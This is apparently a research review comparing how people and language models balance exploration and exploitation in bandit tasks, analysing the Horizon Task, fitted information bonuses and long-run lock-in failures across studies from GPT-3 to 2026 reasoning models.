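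Luo and colleagues examined what the noise measure reflects. The standard model predicted 80.7% of first free choices in short games but only 73.2% in long ones. Neural networks given each participant's identity reached 81.9% and 75.9%, leaving a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap also appeared in each participant's first game, so a strategy that people develop with practice cannot be its only cause.

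The remaining variability may not be pure chance. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a network can only find patterns in recorded data, and the experimenters didn't record participants' attention, boredom or eye movements. Random exploration in this task is the part of a choice that the known facts about the game and the player don't predict, and this definition causes problems when the player is a language model.

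### GPT-3 and the horizon

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran the first well-known Horizon Task experiment on a language model. They presented the task as a casino game with two machines, labelled F and J, and asked the largest GPT-3 model for each choice at temperature zero. The model played 3,200 games, the same number that ten human participants would play in total.

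For the unequal games, Binz and Schulz fitted the equation

P(less-seen machine) = logistic( w₁·D + w₂·h + w₃·D·h + b ),

where D is the less-seen machine's average minus the other's, h is 0 in short games and 1 in long ones, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. Directed exploration should make w₂ positive. GPT-3's w₂ was −0.15 ± 0.27 (P = .58), so the model picked the less-seen machine no more often when it had time to use what it learned. For the equal games they fitted a similar equation, which tests whether choices follow the averages less closely in long games. This effect was not significant either (−0.02 ± 0.02, P = .14). Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 ignored the horizon, and suggested that passive training on text was to blame.

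The margin of 0.27 is a standard error, so the 95% interval for w₂ runs from about −0.68 to 0.38. In the equal games, each point of reward difference was worth 0.18 on the same scale. If that also holds roughly for the unequal games, the largest plausible increase in GPT-3's information bonus is about 2 points. This is half of the 4 points from the rough calculation, so the result is fairly good evidence against a sensible response to the horizon, though it can't rule out a weak one.

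Binz and Schulz then tried twelve versions of the prompt, combining two cover stories (the casino and a choice of investment funds), three currencies (dollars, euros and coins) and two pairs of labels (F and J, or 1 and 2). GPT-3 performed above chance in all twelve and better than people in eleven. Its noise did not increase with the horizon in any version.

When the task was presented as a choice between investment funds called F and J, GPT-3 shifted toward the fund it had seen more often, and the shift was significant in all three currencies. Binz and Schulz suggest that GPT-3 became averse to risk because financial stakes are high, which could be a reasonable adaptation to the story. But if the measure here is again the effect of the horizon, as in the main analysis, a general dislike of unfamiliar funds can't explain the shift, because it would make GPT-3 choose those funds less often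 in short and long games equally. GPT-3 would have to avoid them more when it had longer to learn about them, which is the opposite of directed exploration. That would also mean that the model did not always ignore the horizon.

### Room for a constant bonus

Binz and Schulz wrote that GPT-3 showed no signatures of directed exploration. Their equation tests something narrower, because it also contains the intercept b. When the two machines have equal averages (D = 0) and one choice remains (h = 0), the equation reduces to

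P(less-seen machine) = logistic(b).

If b were 1, GPT-3 would pick the less-seen machine 73% of the time in that situation. With w₂ at zero, it would pick that machine just as often with six choices left. The test would then not detect directed exploration, despite the model's strong preference for the less-seen machine.

The article's main text reports w₂ but gives no value for b, so the published test does not rule out a constant information bonus. UCB with a fixed bonus would produce the same pattern, so a model could explore in response to ignorance without showing a horizon effect. But a positive b would not establish directed exploration either, since the model could be biased toward the option that appears less often in its prompt. Separating these two explanations would require another control, such as a machine that appears only once but whose average the prompt states, so that there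 is nothing left to learn about it.

### Why the models could beat people

GPT-3 lost an average of 2.72 points per choice compared with always picking the better machine, while people lost 3.24. In short games, the two did not detectably differ. In long games, GPT-3 began with a clear lead, but people improved more from choice to choice and had caught up by the end. We would expect this if people use their early choices to learn and recover some of the lost points later.

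*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) found the same combination in newer models. It tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments, including the Horizon Task, again at temperature zero. Its detailed comparison covers seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and the first Claude. All but Google's text-bison earned more than the average person in the Horizon Task. Yet the models showed little directed or random exploration, except for the chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2-70, whose random exploration was above the human level. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models did well mainly by exploiting what they already knew.

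This is possible because the four forced results usually reveal which machine is better. The table shows how often the worse machine has the higher average after the forced choices, using the original payouts.

| True gap between the machines | Worse machine looks better, [2 2] | Worse machine looks better, [1 3] |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 31% | 33% |
| 8 points | 16% | 19% |
| 12 points | 7% | 10% |
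| 20 points | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 30 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Mistakes are common only where they lose few points. Averaged over all these games, a greedy player who takes the machine with the higher average loses about 0.8 points on the first free choice, compared with 7.4 for a player who picks at random. So even perfect exploration could gain less than a point per choice, and it would have only six choices in which to recover the points lost by exploring.

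If Binz and Schulz's games used the original payouts, both GPT-3 and people did much worse than this greedy player. GPT-3's lead would then come from making somewhat fewer plain mistakes than people, and we could learn almost nothing from it about how either explores. The same calculation suggests why a model can be superhuman at the Horizon Task without being good at exploring. It only needs to compare two averages reliably, which a computer program does more consistently than student participants.

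### Noise without randomness

A temperature of zero also complicates the measure of random exploration. Binz and Schulz interpreted GPT-3's sensitivity to the difference in averages as a rudimentary form of random exploration. Ignoring any preference for one label, the slope of 0.18 means that the model picks a machine that is 10 points behind in about one in seven equal games. But at temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time it plays the same game. Its choices look random only because the equation leaves out whatever produced them, such as the order of the results or the particular digits in the prompt.

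Luo and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave people identical games more than once and found that part of the variability in their choices was repeatable, though a substantial part was not. For a language model at temperature zero, all of the variability is repeatable by construction, so the high random exploration of LLaMA-2-70-chat in CogBench can't be noise that the software added to the choice. It is more likely to be inconsistency in how the model processes different games.

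Setting the temperature to zero also hides information about directed exploration, because the output shows only which machine has the higher probability. Suppose the model assigns the less-seen machine a probability of 0.20 in a short game and 0.45 in the matching long game. That would be a large horizon effect, but the model would give the same answer in both games. The effect would be visible only in games where the probability crossed one half. Averaging over many games with different rewards recovers some of this information, but the test is still less sensitive than one that records the probabilities. Binz and Schulz did use choice probabilities for another experiment in the same article, on gambles with stated odds.

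The 3,200 games all came from one model under one wording of the task, so they don't amount to a sample of participants. The three investment prompts show how much the wording can matter.

### Models trained on human choices

Centaur, a later language model, reportedly explores as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict more than 10 million choices by people in 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. When Centaur played the task by itself, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and its information bonus was similar to people's. The researchers note that many contemporary language models lack this kind of exploration.

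Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They also let Centaur play by itself, using the games the original 31 participants played and sampling its choices at a temperature of 1. Centaur did not reproduce the human effect of the horizon. People also pick the better machine more and more often during long games, as they move from exploring to exploiting, but Centaur did not.

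Their explanation is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. In their example, two machines swap odds halfway through a session. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right most of the time, because people rarely switch. When the same model plays on its own, it keeps repeating its last choice and never adapts to the swap. In the Horizon Task, Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a purpose-built psychological model, but this good fit did not carry over to its own play.

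The two results may not contradict each other. Binz and colleagues report the level of the information bonus, whereas Namazova and colleagues measured how often the player picked the machine with the higher true average in short and long games. The second measure combines information seeking with ordinary mistakes, since it doesn't separate [1 3] games from [2 2] games. A model with a human-sized bonus that doesn't change with the horizon could produce both findings. Settling the question would require estimating Centaur's bonus separately for the two horizons, as Wilson and colleagues did for people.

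Even a clear horizon effect in Centaur would be weak evidence about ordinary language models. Centaur was trained on people's choices in this same task, so it could have copied their tendency to try the less-seen machine in long games without having any use for the information. The effect would show that a network of this type can produce the behaviour, but not that training on text leads to it.

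No one appears to have published Horizon Task results for the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, including reasoning models. The newest models in these experiments, the Llama 3.1 family, date from 2024. GPT-3 and most of the models in CogBench are older still, so their failure to respond to the horizon may not hold for current models.

A new run would be cheap, and small changes would make it more informative. Researchers could record the probability of each answer and report the constant preference for the less-seen machine alongside the change with horizon. They could also make the forced results less decisive. Raising the standard deviation of the payouts from 8 to 20 points, on a scale wide enough to fit them, would increase a greedy player's loss on the first free choice of an equal game from 0.7 to 2.6 points. Players would then have more to gain from exploring, especially if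 the long games lasted twenty or thirty choices instead of six.

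## Statistical models fitted to the choices of models and people

The Horizon Task measures exploration on one choice per game, right after the forced choices. Another approach lets the player choose freely throughout and uses statistics to separate the motives. The researcher writes an equation in which value, uncertainty, habit and noise all affect the choice, then finds the weights that make the player's choices most likely. This approach uses every choice and works on existing data. But the weight on uncertainty is reliable only if the equation accurately describes how the player chooses, and for some players it is badly wrong.

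### From choices to an information bonus

The researcher first has to reconstruct what the player could have known in each round. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. For each option it keeps the estimated average Q and its standard deviation S. When the player picks an option and receives reward r, the estimate moves toward r:

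new Q = Q + κ·(r − Q), with κ = S² / (S² + σ²).

The same κ shrinks S² after each observation, so a reward changes Q less the more the player already knows.

If the averages drift over time, old observations become less informative, so uncertainty has to grow back. Between rounds, the filter replaces S² with λ²·S² + σ_d², where λ and σ_d² describe the drift. With the values Zhang and colleagues use (λ = 0.9836, σ_d² = 2.8, σ² = 4), an option the player picks every round has an S of about 2. If the player then ignores it for fifteen rounds, S rises to about 6.

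A softmax rule turns these quantities into choices. The probability of picking option k is

P(k) = exp(β·U(k)) / Σⱼ exp(β·U(j)), where U(k) = Q(k) + φ·S(k) + ρ·L(k),

and L(k) is 1 if the player picked k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The information bonus φ is the number of points that each unit of uncertainty is worth to the player. The perseveration bonus ρ is the number of points that an option gains just for being the last one chosen. β is an inverse temperature, which is easy to misread: a high β means that choices follow U closely, and a low β means more randomness.

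Suppose one option has Q = 50 and S = 2, and a less familiar one has Q = 46 and S = 6. Leaving ρ aside, the table shows how often the player picks the less familiar option.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| β = 0.05 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

At φ = 1, the extra 4 units of uncertainty exactly offset the 4-point deficit. Noise alone (the φ = 0 column) raises the rate from 31% toward 50% but never past it, so it can't explain why a player usually picks the trailing option. A rate of exactly 50% could come from φ = 1 or from pure chance, but we can again distinguish the two using rounds in which the less familiar option leads.

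The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a different equation for two options in 2018:

P(option 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU).

Here V is Q(1) − Q(2), RU is the relative uncertainty S(1) − S(2), and TU is the total uncertainty √(S(1)² + S(2)²). This probit model lets choices become noisier as total uncertainty grows, whereas the softmax equation has a fixed level of noise. Tomov and colleagues explain that the probit model reduces to UCB with some noise when w₃ = 0, to Thompson sampling when w₂ = 0, and to ordinary value-based randomness when both are zero. When they fitted it to the choices of 31 people, all three weights were above zero. The weights on V and RU were nearly equal (0.166 and 0.175), so a unit of relative uncertainty affected choices about as much as a one-point difference in value, much like φ = 1.

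A drug study provides some independent evidence that φ measures something real in people. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues, 2020), 31 men each took L-dopa (which raises dopamine levels), a dopamine receptor blocker and a placebo, in separate sessions a week apart. L-dopa lowered φ but had no detectable effect on β or ρ. If φ were only a by-product of noise or habit, L-dopa should have changed those estimates too.

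### Switching thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues fitted these equations to the choices of language models and people playing the same two games. The simpler game, from Gershman's 2018 work, has two machines with fixed averages and lasts ten rounds. Each of 45 people played it 20 times, and each language model played it 300 times. In the harder game, the averages of four machines start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drift for 300 rounds, with a slow pull toward 50. The human data for this game came from the placebo sessions of the 31 participants in Chakroun and colleagues' study, and each language model played it 15 times.

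The study mainly compares a model that thinks in writing before it chooses with the same model thinking less or not at all. For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the prompt either invited the model to "think out loud" or told it to answer with the number alone. OpenAI's o3-mini has a low and a high thinking setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with a thinking budget of zero. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks, so the study has no such comparison for it. The table shows the fitted φ.

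| Player | Two fixed machines, thinking off or low | Two fixed machines, thinking on or high | Four drifting machines, thinking off or low | Four drifting machines, thinking on or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 0.11 | −7.98 | −10.46 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 | 2.56 | −6.56 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 1.67 | −6.06 | −2.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 1.10 | −4.19 | −2.93 |
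| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 2.55 | −4.42 | −3.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 3.61 | – | −2.46 |
| People | 1.08 | – | 0.88 | – |

(People have only one value per game, which appears in the first column for that game.)

In the two-machine game, thinking raised φ in all five comparisons, and every thinking model except GPT-4o-mini matched or exceeded the human average. β rose as well, so choices became less random. In the probit equation, the weight on relative uncertainty also rose in all five cases. DeepSeek-V3's weight rose from about zero to 0.21, compared with 0.14 for people.

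For most of the thinking models, the φ term also helped to predict choices in runs that Zhang and colleagues left out of the fit. The equation typically gave DeepSeek-R1's choice a probability of 0.70 without φ and 0.77 with it. The term made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3 without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking has the φ closest to the human value, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because the term added almost nothing to the predictions for that model (0.816 against 0.820).

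With four drifting machines, φ was negative for every language model and positive on average for people. DeepSeek-R1 had the least negative φ of the models, but it was almost four standard deviations below the human average, where one standard deviation between individuals was 0.85. Thinking still raised φ in four of the five comparisons.

GPT-4o-mini appears to be an exception partly because of the units of φ. β multiplies the whole bracket containing φ·S, so the actual weight of uncertainty in a choice is β·φ. Thinking cut GPT-4o-mini's β from 0.094 to 0.044, so this weight went from about −0.75 to −0.46, even though φ became more negative. By this measure, thinking reduced the apparent aversion to uncertainty in all five models.

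The prompt includes the statement "You are a real human agent", so a model may be partly imitating how it predicts a person would play. This makes comparisons with people harder to interpret.

### How much exploration ten rounds justify

A φ above the human level is not necessarily an advantage, because it can lead a model to leave a machine with a high estimated reward. At the start of the two-machine game, the filter gives both machines an S of 10. One reward cuts the chosen machine's S to about 3, so the other machine has an advantage of 7φ points, minus the perseveration bonus. With the values fitted to their choices, people should try the second machine unless the first one's estimate is above about 6 points. This threshold is about 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking, 13 for o3-mini on its high setting, and about 20 for DeepSeek-R1.

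A simple plan for comparison is to try the second machine once and then stick with whichever machine looks better. Under this plan, trying the second machine is worthwhile if the first machine's estimate is below about 8 points. People's threshold is close to that, and DeepSeek-R1's is far above it. Ignoring noise, DeepSeek-R1's fitted values imply that it would stay with the first machine in fewer than one game in fifty, compared with about one in five under the simple plan.

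The scores fit this calculation only loosely. With thinking, average regret per game rose from 10.9 to 16.6 for DeepSeek-V3, from 11.0 to 15.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 11.9 to 14.1 for o3-mini. It fell for the other two models. People lost 11.3 points, the average loss for a player who tries each machine once and then never makes a mistake.

DeepSeek-R1's high φ could also come from simply trying every option once. Fitting with the Kalman filter can't separate this habit from a preference for uncertain options, because rewards do not enter the formula for S. In this game, S depends only on how many times the player has chosen a machine, so the most uncertain machine is always the least used one. An untried machine also has by far the largest S, so the second choice of each game strongly influences the estimate of φ.

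Zhang and colleagues fitted the softmax equation to the choices a program made over 300 rounds. The program tries each machine once and then always takes the one with the higher average. It places no value on information, yet its fitted φ was 3.25, not far below DeepSeek-R1's 3.61 in the shorter game.

The results for o3-mini are consistent with the same habit of looking at each machine once and then committing firmly to one. It had a high φ and a high ρ (4.6 points on the high setting). It also explored too little according to a separate equation, which measures how quickly a player's noise fades with experience, because it settled early on whichever machine was ahead.

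The models' written explanations suggest that they do at least some of their exploration for a reason. In one game, Gemini had tried machine 1 twice, for an average of −7, and machine 2 three times, for an average of −5.67. It picked machine 1, explaining that it had played that machine less and wanted "to get a better sense of its average reward". With the filter's values, φ would have to be about 3 to favour that choice. The stated reason is directed exploration, though it refers to a count of tries, and a model's written reasons do not always match how it chooses.

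An experiment can separate the number of times a machine has been tried from the uncertainty about its value by making some machines' payouts vary more than others'. In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras labelled each machine as safe (it always pays the same) or risky (its payouts vary). After one try of each, the player knows the safe machine's value exactly, but the uncertainty about the risky one, S, is still 3.7. When one machine was safe and the other risky, the 116 participants leaned toward the risky one. When both were risky, their choices followed the difference in value less closely than when both were safe.

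This design would be a better test for language models than two equally noisy machines, but it would still need a control, like the coin version of option B, to account for any preference for variable payoffs.

### Testing the fitting method

A parameter recovery test checks whether the fitting procedure can estimate parameter values that the researcher already knows. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players of the four-machine game whose choices followed the softmax equation exactly, with weights like those of people. The simulated players had an average φ of 0.879, and the procedure estimated 0.872. It also recovered β (0.168, estimated at 0.171) and ρ (5.45, estimated at 5.41).

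This is good evidence that the procedure can separate φ, ρ and β in data from human-like players. It is less informative about the language models, because their fitted values are far from the human ones and each model had 15 runs instead of 100. The test also doesn't show what happens when a player doesn't follow the equation.

Statisticians call that problem misspecification, and fitting the model to known algorithms shows how serious it is here. Epsilon-greedy explores without regard to uncertainty, so its φ should be zero. In the two-machine game with 300 rounds, its fitted φ was −4.5 when it chose at random 10% of the time and +27 when it did so 90% of the time. The +27 arises partly because β falls almost to zero, and dividing a small weight on S by a tiny β gives a huge φ.

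Thompson sampling with two options should have a probit weight of zero on relative uncertainty, but the fitted weight was −0.32. A likely reason is that the program started with different beliefs from those the filter assumed. In the four-machine game its φ was −13, which would mean a strong aversion to uncertainty. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* explains that the option with the higher estimate is guaranteed the larger share of choices only when there are two options. Thompson sampling is therefore not purely random exploration in the four-machine game, but this does not make a strong aversion to uncertainty more plausible.

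UCB's φ of about −10 in the four-machine game is the most relevant error, because the same mistake could affect the results for the language models. UCB adds a bonus for unfamiliar options but assumes that each machine's average is fixed. After twenty tries of a machine, its bonus is small, even if the last try was a hundred rounds ago. The Kalman filter assumes that the averages drift, so by then it gives the machine a large S. When UCB doesn't choose the machine, the equation treats this as avoiding the unknown, although under UCB's assumption there is little left to learn about it.

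A language model could make the same assumption. The prompt for the four-machine game mentions only "uncertain rewards over time" and does not state that the averages change. Zhang and colleagues observe that both the models and UCB committed heavily to some machines by about round 50, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusted only later. People may have known that the averages change. Chakroun and colleagues varied the order of the three drug sessions, so roughly two thirds of the participants had already played at least 300 rounds on another day before their placebo session.

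The negative φ values therefore support only the conclusion that, in this game, the models returned to neglected machines less often than a player who understood the drift would. They do not establish that language models avoid uncertainty in general. To find out why the models returned less often, an experimenter could state in the prompt that the averages drift and run the game again. If φ then became positive, the models were mistaken about the environment. If it stayed near −3, a lack of directed exploration would be a much more likely explanation.

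Despite their negative φ, several thinking models lost about as little reward as people did over the 300 rounds.

### Repetition that looks like aversion to uncertainty

The perseveration bonus matters because the last option chosen is usually also one of the best known. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2 and φ = 1, the player picks the less familiar option half the time. If the player also has a ρ of 4 and chose the familiar option last time, that share drops to 31%, the same as for a player with no information bonus and no perseveration bonus. An equation without ρ can account for the drop only with a lower φ.

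This happens in data from people playing the four-machine game, where removing ρ from the equation cuts φ from 0.88 to 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.15. A researcher who used the shorter equation would have found no clear evidence that people explore in a directed way. Chakroun and colleagues compared eight models of the same participants' choices, and the one with both an information bonus and a perseveration bonus predicted them best. They report the same result for data from the study that introduced the drifting game.

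The equation already includes ρ, so omitting it cannot be the cause of the language models' negative φ in this game. Removing ρ changes DeepSeek-R1's φ only from −2.46 to −2.26, and no model's φ changes sign. However, ρ covers only the most recent choice. Suppose a model usually picks the machine it has picked most over the last fifty rounds but occasionally tries another. When it returns to its usual machine, ρ favours the one it is leaving, so another term must account for the return. The usual machine also has the smallest S, so a negative φ fits well. A longer-lasting habit of this kind could therefore still look like aversion to uncertainty.

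A better equation would add a bonus that depends on how often the player has recently chosen each option. The experimenter can also interrupt the habit directly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* by temporarily hiding buttons, so that a player whose preferred button disappeared had to choose among the others.

### Rigid choices between equal options

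Wang and colleagues found that models can have a strong tendency to repeat their choices when they cannot reason before choosing. In their game, two planets each gave a reward a quarter of the time, and the models had to reply with a single token, X or Y. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 played 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four sampling settings. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only about 3% of unrewarded trials, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

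Averages across runs can hide a model's tendency to repeat one choice within a run. At a temperature of 1 and a stricter sampling setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall, close to the human averages of 49% and 51%. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for people. In a typical run, DeepSeek chose one planet almost every time, and the overall split was even only because the preferred planet differed between runs.

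Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' small preference for the first-named planet grew into a persistent habit. Nearly all runs began on Planet X, and early rewards there made the models more likely to stay. Over whole runs, however, only Gemini clearly favoured X, choosing it 61% of the time at temperature zero. GPT-4.1's preference for X was within the margin of error, and DeepSeek had none. The persistence is well established for all three models, but the name-order explanation fits Gemini best. Many DeepSeek runs must have left X early and then stuck to Y just as firmly.

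To explain the persistence, Wang and colleagues fitted an equation with a learning rate and an inverse temperature, but no terms for uncertainty or perseveration. The learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22. The inverse temperature was at least 4.998 in every setting, and the upper limit was 5. They interpret these values as slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice, and argue that the limit did not distort the result.

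A short calculation casts doubt on that interpretation. If a reward counts as 1, as their totals suggest, the value of the planet the model keeps choosing settles around 0.25, while the value of a planet it has never tried stays at zero, where it started. Even at the maximum inverse temperature of 5, the equation then predicts that the model picks its usual planet only 78% of the time. At a sampling temperature of zero, the models actually stayed after about 91% to 97% of unrewarded trials, and DeepSeek stayed after about 85% even at a sampling temperature of 2. The equation can't produce behaviour this rigid, so we would expect the estimated inverse temperature to be at or near its maximum.

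Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate might reflect a misspecified equation and suggest adding perseveration. A ρ term could account for the repeated choices without implying that the models follow tiny differences in value so closely. The fit would still not measure directed exploration unless the equation also included the uncertainty about each planet. Even then, the estimate of φ would probably have a wide margin of error, because a model that almost never leaves its first choice provides little data for estimating it.

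## Long runs of repeated choice

A model that almost never leaves its first choice produces little variation to fit statistically, but a long game shows how this rigidity hurts its results. A single choice of the option that looks best is easy to justify, since a good agent should choose that way most of the time. Only a long run shows whether the agent ever returns to an option that did badly by chance early on.

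Such bad luck is common. Suppose one button gives a reward 60% of the time and another 40%. After ten tries of each, the better button has the lower average in about 13% of games. An agent that then never presses it again can't discover the mistake.

### Two ways to fail

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call it a suffix failure when an agent never again chooses the best option after some round. They usually count from the halfway point, so in a game of 100 rounds the agent fails if it doesn't pick the best option in any of the last 50. Even a good agent will sometimes fail this way, because it doesn't know which option is best. On their harder task, UCB had suffix failures in 2% of games and Thompson sampling in 1%, compared with 48% for the greedy policy.

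An agent can avoid suffix failures by never settling on one option. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps spreading its choices about evenly and doesn't use what it has learned. The evenness score is the least-chosen option's share of the rounds, multiplied by the number of options. It is 1 if the agent chooses all options equally often and 0 if it leaves any option untried. In a good agent, the score falls as the game goes on.

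Total reward separates good players from bad ones only slowly. On the harder task, a player stuck on a worse button loses 20 rewards over 100 rounds, so a player who gets stuck in half of all games loses 10 on average. Judging by its median score, Thompson sampling loses about 11 over the same period, because it also misses rewards while learning which button is best. Over the next 100 rounds, the player who gets stuck in half of all games loses another 10 on average, while Thompson sampling loses only about 6. Longer games would widen the gap, but every round requires another call to the model.

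### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

The harder task had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. An easier task had four buttons, one with a 75% chance of reward and the others 25%. Most games lasted 100 rounds. In the harder task, GPT-3.5 played 20 games with each prompt and temperature setting. GPT-4, which was slower and more expensive, played 10 games with each of ten settings. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 also played 10 games per setting, but with more settings.

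Of GPT-4's ten settings, seven produced suffix failures in 20% to 70% of games, two produced uniform-like failures, and one succeeded. The table shows some of the results on the harder task.

| Player | Games with a suffix failure | Evenness score | Rounds in which it chose the best-looking button |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
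| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summarised history | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with a probability for each button | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and request to reason | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| GPT-4, the same with the request to reason repeated | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 tended either to find the best button quickly and keep pressing it or to press it only a handful of times. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended these games to 500 rounds, the second outcome occurred in more than 60% of them.

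GPT-4 chose the button that looked best so far in only about half of the rounds, so this was not simply greedy play. It must often have stayed with a button after another had begun to look better. Summarising the history raised the share to 99%, but suffix failures remained just as common, so GPT-4 became competent at greedy play but still did not explore.

In a later paper, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested separately whether models could use results. They gave models a complete record of the rewards from five buttons and asked which button had the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and tended to do worse as the record grew longer or the averages got closer. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. So part of the 2024 result came from difficulty reading long lists of rewards, which newer models have largely overcome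 in tasks this simple.

The other two models did worse than GPT-4. On the harder task, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in up to 85% of games and Llama 2 in 50% to 100%. These rates can exceed the greedy policy's 48% because that policy starts by trying every button once, whereas an agent that sticks with the first of five buttons will be wrong four times out of five. GPT-3.5's evenness score at its worst settings was 0.00, so it left at least one button untried in nearly every game.

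### The prompt that worked

The prompt that succeeded with GPT-4, run at temperature zero, combined a hint, a summary of the history and a request to reason in writing. The hint was only the phrase "You are a bandit algorithm" and did not mention exploration, whereas the hint in the advertising version of the task told the model to balance exploration and exploitation. The prompt repeated the request to reason because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when asked only once.

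Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran 40 games of 200 rounds with this prompt, and another 40 with the raw history in place of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in one game with the summary (3%) and five with the raw history (12%). They conclude that the summary is important, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. A parallel study they describe, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, provides some further support. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both succeeded on the same harder task when the prompt adjusted past results for how likely the model had been to choose each option, and both failed without this adjustment.

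Although the prompt gave GPT-4 a lot of help, GPT-4 must have supplied the rule for choosing buttons, even if it knew that rule from a textbook. The prompt's summary included the counts and averages that the UCB formula needs, and the word "bandit" hinted at where to find such a formula. But the prompt didn't specify how much to value an unfamiliar button or when to go back to one. With almost the same prompt, minus the repeated request, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of games and Llama 2 in all of them.

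We can't tell from these games which kind of rule GPT-4 followed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues find that its play with this prompt most resembles Thompson sampling. But none of the games included a control like the coin version of option B, so a rule that sent GPT-4 back to neglected buttons for no good reason would also have passed.

The word "bandit" seems to change what some models do. Austin and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-3.1 32B three options with meaningless names and ten rounds. It tried an average of 2.5 options when the prompt called the task a bandit problem, but only 1.4 when the options were a farmer's fields and 1.2 when they were clothes to recommend. Each average comes from just ten games, and the clothing story also contained extra details about the user, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a model that explores only when the prompt uses the technical name of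 the problem is unlikely to explore in ordinary work, where prompts won't include that name.

### Asking a model to explore

*Exploration with Foundation Models* compared two prompts that differed in a single phrase. Both told the model to maximise its total reward. The implicit prompt added "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the explicit one added "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on games with three and five arms, and each arm's probability of success was drawn at random for each game. The explicit wording clearly reduced regret, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret.

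In further games with two arms, GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' reward probabilities differed by 40 or 60 percentage points, but fell behind when they differed by 20. Large differences take little exploration to detect. If the arms give a reward 70% and 30% of the time, ten tries of each will rank them wrongly in only about 2% of games, compared with 13% for 60% and 40%. GPT-4 could therefore have done well at 40 points or more by trying both arms briefly and then choosing greedily. The study reports regret but not suffix failures, so we can't tell how often the explicit wording prevented a model from getting stuck.

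Austin and colleagues used a blunter instruction, "Make sure to explore", and warned that the options' names might be misleading. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-32B in the bandit story, with arms named by rank. UCB's regret was 0.15 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Prompt | Names match the rewards | Best and worst names swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Warning | 0.07 | 0.47 |
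| Warning and instruction to explore | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The instruction made Qwen try all three arms in every game, which helped a great deal when the names were wrong and did some harm when they were accurate.

Qwen's behaviour without the warning was arguably reasonable. The top-ranked arm was named "Highest Reward", and an agent that believes this has nothing to learn by trying the others. A first reward of 25 doesn't contradict the name, since the agent hasn't seen the rewards from the other arms. The experiment may therefore measure how far the model trusts labels more than how it handles uncertainty. The model's preference for arms with flattering names such as "Phenomenal" is harder to defend. Giving such names to the worst arm also raised Qwen's regret.

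The names usually had little effect on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In most conditions it tried all three arms in the first three rounds and then kept choosing the best one, with a regret of 0.15. The main exception was the clothing story, where its regret was 0.07 when the clothes suited to the weather gave the best reward and 0.56 when they gave the worst. Longer reasoning may explain part of Gemini's advantage, because it could reason at any length while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens.

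Gemini often did worse when told to explore. In the bandit story with the rank names swapped, its regret was 0.17 with the warning alone and 0.23 with the instruction added. The rewards had no noise, so the extra tries gave it no new information. However, the prompt described the rewards as random draws and showed only averages, so Gemini had some reason to check again. Still, the result shows that an instruction can produce more exploration than the situation calls for.

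### Reasoning models in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the full 2024 experiment with 2026 reasoning models. The closest evidence comes from other long tasks, where early lock-in is still common.

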